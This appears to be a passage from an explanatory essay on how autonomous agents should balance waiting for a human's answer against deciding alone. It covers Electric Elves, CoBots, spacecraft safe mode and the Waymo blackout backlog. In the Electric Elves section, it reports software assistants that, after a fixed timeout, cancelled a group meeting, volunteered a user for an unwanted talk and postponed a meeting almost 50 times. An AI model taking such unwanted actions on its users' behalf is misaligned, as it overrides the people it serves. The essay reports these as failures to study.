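After the practice tests in the second row, Canadian surgeons carried out 22 remote operations with delays of 135 to 140 milliseconds and no major complications during surgery. The true rate of such complications could still be as high as about 13%, at 95% confidence. A second surgeon and a full team were with each patient and could take over.

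The review's own experiment tested how long a delay must be before people change their behaviour. In its main phases, twelve men steered a robot arm through eight gates along a path that rose and fell. The experimenters added delays of up to 2.5 seconds to the video's existing delay of 0.25 to 0.5 seconds. When the added delay exceeded about 1.5 seconds, the men began to alternate between moving and pausing, which preserved accuracy but took more time.

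Operators who are free to pause can stay accurate by taking longer, so the experimenters gave them a limit of 90 seconds and a signal for when to pass each gate. Errors then tended to increase with delay, and some men couldn't finish in time. The study puts the threshold at 1.5 to 2 seconds of added delay, but the evidence for an exact threshold is weak because the differences in the timed phase were not statistically significant for the men as a group. The comparison between timed and untimed runs still shows why completion time and accuracy have to be measured together.

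None of these thresholds applies directly to a vehicle in traffic, because the gates, like Black's blocks, stayed in place while the men paused.

### When to ask for a plan

Like these operators, an agent that consults its mentor waits through one delay per exchange, and it can wait less by asking for a plan instead of a single action. Suppose a task takes 100 actions, the delay is 3.5 seconds, and each action has a 95% chance of going as expected. If the agent asks before every attempt and repeats any action that goes wrong, it waits about 368 seconds. If it asks for ten actions at a time and asks again as soon as one goes wrong, it completes 7.6 actions per plan on average and waits about 46 seconds.

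The benefit of plans depends on the delay and on how predictable the task is. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, plans would save only about nine seconds of waiting, and the mentor could easily spend longer than that writing them. If half of all actions went wrong, ten-action plans would only halve the waiting time, and most of each plan would go unused.

Plans also help less if the agent's questions are unrelated. In the earlier example, an agent lost 100,000 steps by asking 1,000 questions with a delay of 100 steps each. If its unfamiliar states came in runs of ten and the mentor could foresee each run, 100 plans would reduce the loss to 10,000 steps. If they came one at a time, with long familiar stretches between them, the agent would still need 1,000 separate answers.

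The agent must also notice when a plan no longer fits the situation. In the move-and-wait experiments, a person looked at the result after every move and decided what to do next. An agent with a ten-action plan has to make that check itself nine times before it asks the mentor again.

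## What deployed systems do while they wait

In June 2000, members of a research group at the University of Southern California began using software assistants called Fridays, part of a system named Electric Elves. The system ran around the clock and handled meetings, lunch orders and invitations to give talks. Before each meeting, a user's Friday had to tell the other attendees whether the user would be on time. The user, who served as the mentor, usually knew the answer but could be hard to reach when running late.

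### Why waiting for the user failed

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) explains that the first version learned from each user's past answers when to decide and when to ask. Once it had asked, it waited indefinitely for an answer while the other attendees wasted time in the meeting room.

The developers then set a limit of five minutes, after which Friday decided by itself. This helped at first, but in daily use it led to serious mistakes. One Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. Friday had asked its user because it was a poor judge of these questions, and waiting five minutes did not improve its judgment. A third Friday followed a rule it had learned and postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time.

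### Weighing a reply against the cost of waiting

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a calculation. Let Q_H be the value of the user's decision, Q_A the value of Friday's own, and W(t) the cost of leaving the matter undecided for t minutes. If p(t) is the probability density of a reply after t minutes, and Friday takes the decision back after u minutes, the expected value is

$$\int_0^{u} p(t)\,\big[Q_H-W(t)\big]\,dt+P(\tau>u)\,\big[Q_A-W(u)\big]$$

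The first term covers replies that arrive in time. The second covers the cases in which Friday gives up and decides alone.

If the chance of a reply is a constant ρ per minute, a simple rule follows. Friday should keep waiting as long as

$$\rho\,(Q_H-Q_A)>W'(u)$$

where W′ is the rate at which the cost is rising. Users at their desks took five minutes to reply on average, while users with a handheld device took an hour. Suppose that the user's decision is worth 40 units more than Friday's, and that waiting costs 1 unit per minute at first, with this rate doubling every five minutes. Friday should then wait 15 minutes for a user at a desk. By that time, another minute costs 8 units and brings about a 20% chance of gaining 40. For a user with a handheld device, another minute is worth only 0.67 units even at the start, so Friday should decide at once. If the user's advantage is 400 units instead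 of 40, the waits become 32 and 14 minutes. A five-minute limit is wrong in all four cases.

The rule changes if the loss from waiting grows at a steady rate. The comparison is then the same at every moment, so Friday should either decide immediately or wait for as long as the reply takes. If its own decision could be catastrophic, Q_A is hugely negative and Friday should wait much longer, but only if waiting can't itself lead to a catastrophe. In the model, the loss from waiting grows gradually, whereas a fallback with a safe waiting time may cause no loss until it suddenly fails.

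Friday could also postpone the meeting to give the user more time to reply, at a fixed penalty. Scerri and colleagues find that this is most useful when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time doesn't help if the user is about to answer anyway or can't be reached. Each further postponement annoys the other attendees more, so the designers increased the penalty for repeated postponements and ruled out a fourth.

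These actions combine into strategies such as "ask, postpone, ask again, decide". The model gives the following values for some of the simpler ones:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.1 |
| Small meeting, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
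| Large meeting, in the office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| Large meeting, away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10^17 | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm from waiting grows exponentially, so their exact size means little. The last row is more informative, showing that asking first is no better than deciding at once when a large meeting is about to start and the user is away. A reply is unlikely to arrive before the harm from waiting outweighs the reply's value.

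### Seven months with Friday

For each meeting, the version in daily use solved a Markov decision process with 2,800 states that also accounted for the user's movements. From June to December 2000, the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings for ten users. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the Fridays usually made at least half of these changes on their own. According to Scerri and colleagues, none of the earlier serious errors recurred. The remaining mistakes were small, such as asking a few minutes sooner than necessary.

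This evidence is encouraging but informal. The developers were among the users, and no comparison group used a simpler rule over the same months. Some users also started coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and postponed the meeting. The theorems in earlier sections assume that the mentor's policy stays the same whatever the agent does.

Making an error more serious can lead an agent to ask for help more often or less often. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, Friday's policy first asked the user in more situations and then in fewer. If the penalty is small, a needless postponement does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. If it is very large, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't postpone, so it needs the user most when the penalty is moderate.

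Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to ask in certain situations. If these rules forbid every action in some state, the planner treats that state as forbidden and avoids any action that might lead to it, as a shield does. The rules apply however harmful waiting becomes, so a user who requires Friday to ask can bring back the original problem of attendees left waiting in the meeting room.

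Where conditions hardly vary, the best strategy can be very simple. Friday's designers found that three lines of code, which asked and then decided at a suitable time, could replace the whole planner for one task, choosing who would present at research meetings. On three past occasions, the code would have closed the bidding with 20% to 26% of the available time left, compared with 14% to 29% for the planner.

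### Going to find a mentor

Friday could only send another message, but a mobile robot can go and look for somebody. The CoBots at Carnegie Mellon University ran errands in office buildings. They had no arms, according to the Robotics Institute's *CoBot Mobile Service Robots*, so they had to ask people to handle objects for them. Rosenthal and Veloso, in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, consider a robot that needs someone to press a lift button but finds nobody at the lift.

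Rosenthal and Veloso propose that the robot plan a trip to an office or another occupied place and bring somebody back. This is more work for the helper than pressing a button in passing, so they asked potential helpers in a survey how far they would walk, when the robot could interrupt them and how often they would help. The planner uses these preferences to choose which offices to try, with the aim of keeping both interruptions and task time low.

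Suppose somebody passes the lift every ten minutes on average. The robot needs one minute to try an office, each office has a 25% chance of containing a willing helper, and the walk back takes two minutes. Searching takes six minutes on average, which is faster than waiting. At lunchtime, when somebody passes every two minutes, the robot should stay at the lift. It can make this choice only if it has information about how people's availability varies with time and place.

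Four CoBot robots travelled more than 1,000 kilometres in three years, according to Veloso, Coltin and Rosenthal (2017). This is good evidence that robots can work for long periods while relying on people for help, but it doesn't show how often help failed to come. Late help also did little harm, because a robot in a corridor can wait for hours.

### Planned silence and safe mode

A Mars rover's mentors are controllers on Earth, who are too far away to guide each movement. They usually send the rover a plan for at least a day's work, and it steers around obstacles or stops by itself. About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts the radio link, so controllers stop sending commands for roughly two weeks. They know the dates years in advance, so they can park the rover somewhere safe and leave it with simple tasks. An agent that loses its mentor without warning can't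 be prepared in this way, so it has to be in a safe place already.

When a spacecraft has an unexpected fault, it can enter safe mode, in which it stops its scientific work, keeps essential systems running and waits for instructions. On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons spacecraft was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and contacted Earth. A message and its reply took about nine hours, but controllers had the spacecraft back on its planned observations by 7 July.

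When a fault occurred ten days before New Horizons' closest approach to Pluto, waiting for instructions in safe mode was the better fallback. But the spacecraft kept moving while it waited, so if the same fault had struck during closest approach, it would have passed Pluto with no second chance to observe it. Engineers had therefore programmed it to try to recover from faults on its own during the flyby and continue its observations, because the time it could safely wait would be shorter than the delay in getting an answer.

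### How Waymo's backlog arose

Waymo's cars did not change their rule in this way during the San Francisco power cut. A car that had asked about a dark signal waited until the answer came, as the first version of Friday did. The first signals went dark at about noon, and Waymo does not explain why requests surged only five hours later.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. It says they had worked well in smaller outages and that it was adapting them to its current scale. A check that delays each car by a few seconds is reasonable when cars need it one at a time. As replies slowed, the chance of an answer in the next minute fell and each extra minute at a junction did more harm. Under the waiting-time rule, both changes count against waiting, but the cars had no rule for when to stop waiting and decide for themselves.

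An early report, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), says the blackout also knocked out mobile networks, which is another possible cause. Cars without a signal would have been unable to reach any workers, so adding more would not have helped. In its account to the regulator, Waymo blames only the surge in requests. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure".

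### Why the road was a bad place to wait

Each stopped car was probably safe for its own passengers, but it also blocked other people. At 5:32 p.m. dispatchers sent firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first unit arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another unit. SFMTA reports that a dispatcher called Waymo's hotline for first responders at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie had meanwhile texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on Grant Avenue.

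The hotline was meant to clear cars that had stopped in the wrong place, but like the cars, it depended on people who were too busy to answer. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers made 31 calls to it and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The models in earlier sections include a mentor who answers late, but they don't include a second queue of people trying to report agents that are still waiting for the mentor.

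The cars also blocked each other. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company treats each car as independent. Waymo lists yielding behind another stationary vehicle as a possible reason for a stop. One car's wait could therefore make the next car stop, whereas the theorems apply to a single agent whose waiting affects nobody else.

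Suspending the service at 5:55 p.m. did not clear the streets at once. The city received most of its reports about driverless cars between 6 and 8 p.m. Returning cars still had to cross the blacked-out area, and Waymo's facilities had been losing power since about 3 p.m. At 8:24 p.m. the chief executive told Lurie that all cars had pulled over or were heading back to base.

### What the counts leave open

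Waymo at first refused to say how many cars had stalled. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative cited trade secrets at a hearing in January. Three weeks later, the company reported 1,593 stops and said that over 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. Workers or first responders had to retrieve the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits that percentage. It also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but only 829 Waymo cars were in the area, so it seems to have counted stops as cars.

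City records, by contrast, may undercount incidents. SFMTA found 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but warns that staff had little time to write reports during the emergency. The backlog of requests also can't explain every obstruction, because a Waymo car was already blocking firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., before requests surged.

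These counts are not enough to calculate how often waiting goes wrong, which would also require the number of requests, how long each car waited and where it stood. They also don't show whether another policy would have been better, such as having each car cross with care, as at a four-way stop, after two minutes without an answer. To estimate the risk of that policy, one would need to know how often workers tell a waiting car not to go, and what would have happened if it had gone. If workers almost never refuse, the check adds little safety.

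The cars' successful crossings place only a loose limit on the accident rate. Even if all 7,000 had been independent and free of accidents, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,300 crossings, at 95% confidence. Some of those cars had probably received confirmation first, so the record does not show how safely cars cross when they decide alone.

### What has changed since

Waymo decided to give its cars information about blackouts, which improves their decisions at dark traffic signals and makes requests for remote help less useful. It has also set up internal alerts for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can respond sooner. Neither change limits how long a car may wait. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a major failure, as Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco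 outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports.

Rules California adopted in April 2026 require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials order cars out of an area electronically, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The 30-second limit applies to calls like those from the dispatchers on hold, not to requests from the cars. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that the rules set standards for remote assistants and require more reporting of immobilized vehicles. Those reports could eventually supply some of the missing rates.

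The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert. Three days later, Waymo cars were again stuck in San Francisco, in traffic around the Fourth of July celebrations. KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026) reports that tow trucks had to remove some cars whose batteries, according to the company, had died in the jam. Even a stopped car can wait safely for only a limited time if it needs power to move away afterwards. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie then asked the state for standards covering major events and emergencies.

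In November 2026 the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo had recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June because their software sometimes failed to recognise such zones. Failing to recognise a closed road would not prompt a car to request help, so a faster answer from a remote worker would not have stopped it.
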